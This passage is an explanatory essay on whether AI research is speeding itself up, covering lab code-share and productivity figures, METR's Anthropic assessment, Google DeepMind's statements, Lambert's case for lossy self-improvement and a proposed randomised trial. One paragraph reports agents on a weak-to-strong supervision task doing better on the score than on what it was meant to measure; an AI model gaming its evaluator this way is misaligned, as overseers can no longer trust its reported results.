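| Limit of the total | 20 points | 25 points | none |

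In the middle column, every agent is a better improver than its parent, yet the gains still shrink and the total never passes 25 points. Finding that improved agents are better improvers would therefore not be enough to show that the search can sustain itself. The researchers would have to compare several generations, using a scale with a high enough maximum that scores would not level off while the agents were still improving.

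If the gains shrank in both chains, the researchers could continue the search from the last agent after giving it a stronger language model, a more sensitive evaluator or permission to change parts of the system that had been held fixed. Whichever change restored the gains would be the best evidence yet of what had been limiting the search.

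## Whether AI research as a whole is speeding itself up

AI laboratories run a much larger version of the same loop. People and models propose ideas, write code and run experiments, and the results go into the next model, which then helps with further research. This loop matters far more in practice than a program that rewrites its own harness, but it is weaker evidence about search over heuristics. AIDE² kept its language model and spending limits fixed while the harness changed. In a laboratory, the staff, chips, data, tests and models all change in the same year, so faster progress could come from any of them.

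Spending is particularly hard to separate from self-improvement. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in the first part of 2026. More revenue pays for more computing, which helps produce better models, which bring in more revenue. This feedback loop would work even if people did all the research.

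### Code written and tasks completed

The most detailed figures from inside laboratories come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

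Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions. People are also poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

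Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding could overstate how much it speeds up research, because engineers do other work and research also needs computing. Suppose an engineer spends half the working day writing code, and AI makes that part eight times faster. A day's work now takes 1/2 + 1/16, or about 56 per cent of a day, so the engineer works about 1.78 times as fast. If labour contributes a third of research output and computing two-thirds, roughly how Ho and Whitfill divide OpenAI's research spending, then speeding up everyone by that much with the same chips makes the laboratory about 21 per cent faster (1.78^(1/3) ≈ 1.21).

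Anthropic has already run into limits other than the speed of writing code. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

Completed tasks are a better measure than lines of code, and here too the improvement was fast:

| Anthropic's test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Making a small model's training code run faster | about 3 times as fast (May 2025) | about 52 times as fast (April 2026) |
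| Succeeding at the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26 per cent (late 2025) | 76 per cent (May 2026) |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher who had gone off course | 51 per cent (November 2025) | 64 per cent (April 2026) |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code four times as fast, so Claude is now far better than people at this task. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against expecting similar speed-ups in real training. For the success rates in the second row, another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded without corrections.

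The last row is the closest to research judgement, but Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If these rates held generally, researchers would have to choose poorly at more than two-thirds of such moments for Claude to make the better choice more than half the time. So Claude could be useful as a second opinion long before it could replace the researcher.

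In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This fits the view that a search depends on its evaluator, since the agents did better on the score than on what it was meant to measure.

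A stricter test is to give agents the research question from an unpublished paper and have the paper's authors grade the results. The model cannot have read the answer in training, and the graders know how hard the work was. The test still cannot measure whether an agent would have chosen a question worth asking, because people have already chosen it.

OpenAI's figures show that it uses agents heavily but still needs people. Until June 2026, its agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Running time doesn't measure results, since an agent can run all day and fail. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the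 agents wrote.

The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August. This measure tracks the pace of research more closely than lines of code do, but OpenAI's computing supply had also grown significantly, so it is unclear from this record how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

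### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's two accounts of its own progress seem to contradict each other. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although the company was automating some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), by the news site Decrypt, reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. It also reports that the laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

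On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help people design, train and debug their successors. He did not claim that this process runs on its own, as Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. But agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

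The two statements can both be true. Suppose the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last, and AI lets researchers do twice as much work in the same time. Progress would continue at the same rate, but without AI it would have been half as fast. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though progress did not accelerate.

The statements also cover different periods and different kinds of progress. Kavukcuoglu was explaining a faster release schedule as well as better models, and three more Gemini 4 models followed Argon by 18 November. A laboratory can release several models that trade off speed and depth differently without making a separate research advance for each one.

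The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the cause of the recent gains. Google credited computing and organisation in October, and Kavukcuoglu credited AI in November. The October finding is better evidence about the pace because it draws on an index Google had tracked over time, while Kavukcuoglu gave his own judgement. But a steady index does not rule out a small acceleration, or one that began after October.

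### A faster pace at Anthropic

METR found a different result at Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

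The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

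Including unreleased models also changes the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The data from internal models fit that pattern less well, and adding the latest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

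METR's staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause, and METR thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

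Outsiders cannot easily check whether AI research is speeding itself up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was therefore correct on that indicator, but readers could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

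Faster growth on benchmarks can also have causes that do not compound. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, estimates that this length has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending. A laboratory can increase that share fiftyfold by raising it from 1 to 50 per cent, but after that it can at most double it. Progress could look like the start of a runaway loop while the share is rising and then return to its earlier pace.

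### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expected something like this in early 2026. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to AI research and will bring large gains. But he thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because friction will break the three conditions a runaway loop needs: models must be able to keep producing better models, each improvement must be bigger than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues.

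Lambert argues that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, as Karpathy's autoresearch does, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He thinks most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent without damaging other abilities. CoEvoBench found a similar problem on a small scale, when changes to a harness undid the benefit of earlier training.

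Lambert thinks the biggest obstacle to rapid progress is the diminishing returns from using more agents at once. A researcher can benefit from three or four agents, and perhaps from 30, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents based on the same model also tend to propose the same solutions. Suppose a model solves one problem in ten on average. If its attempts were independent, ten agents would solve 65 per cent of the problems. But if the model has a one-in-three chance of solving each of 30 per cent of the problems and no chance of solving the rest, ten agents would solve only 29 per cent, and a thousand would solve 30.

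Lambert's last source of friction is organisational. Someone has to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing, and he does not expect companies to hand this decision to AI. He thinks this slows progress only a little compared with the other sources.

The best reply to Lambert is that AI research may not need much of what he thinks models lack. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models now do well. If people choose research directions while AI does the rest, each person can direct far more work. Models' judgement may also improve as their other abilities have, and Anthropic sees an early sign of this in Claude's rising score on the test of choosing a better next step.

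Agents can also give tasks to other agents, so people don't have to think of all 300. OpenAI already counts such subagents in its figures. Delegation solves the problem of assigning work but not that of similar ideas, because the subagents may share the first agent's blind spots.

METR's findings give the reply some empirical support. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. A doubled pace counts against Lambert if it keeps rising, but it does not settle the matter yet, because he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step and pointed out that a curve that later levels off can look exponential at first.

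A loop can lose part of every gain to friction and still accelerate, as in Burtsev's model, so friction alone does not settle the question either. Lambert gives good reasons to expect such losses but does not estimate their size.

### How to separate compounding from spending

When spending is also rising, total progress is not enough to tell whether a loop sustains itself. For example, two laboratories might each need 1.5 times as much research for each new generation of models as for the one before. At laboratory A, better models make research 1.3 times as fast with each generation, and more chips and staff multiply that speed by 1.4, for a combined speedup of 1.82 times. At laboratory B, better models alone make research 1.82 times as fast with each generation, and spending stays constant.

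| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed for each new generation | 1.5 times as much | 1.5 times as much |
| Speed-up from better models | 1.3 times | 1.82 times |
| Speed-up from more chips and staff | 1.4 times | none |
| Time per generation while these trends last | 18 per cent less each time | 18 per cent less each time |
| Time per generation with constant spending | 15 per cent more each time | 18 per cent less each time |

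Someone who saw only the release dates could not tell laboratory A from laboratory B. Laboratory A's own models speed up its research, and its staff could truthfully call AI a major factor, but its progress would start to slow as soon as its budget stopped growing. Only laboratory B has a feedback loop that compounds without a growing budget.

The most useful measurement therefore compares how much each new model speeds up research, given the same staff and computing, to how much harder the next improvement has become. A laboratory could measure the speed-up by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and last year's to others, with equal staff and computing, and recording how far each team reduces the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard. It could measure the growing difficulty by keeping some teams on one old model for several generations and recording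 how much longer each further reduction takes. If the speed-up from new models repeatedly exceeded the increase in difficulty, the loop would be compounding.

Such a trial would have to randomise whole teams, not single tasks. METR (2026) found that its trials of how much AI speeds up software developers had become unreliable because developers withheld the work that suited AI best. The laboratory would also have to enforce the computing budgets. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the computing allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing. If computing moved between teams in this way during a trial, it would hide the effect of the models.

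The main drawback is that a laboratory would have to withhold the best model from some researchers for months, which it may be unwilling to do if it is competing closely with others.
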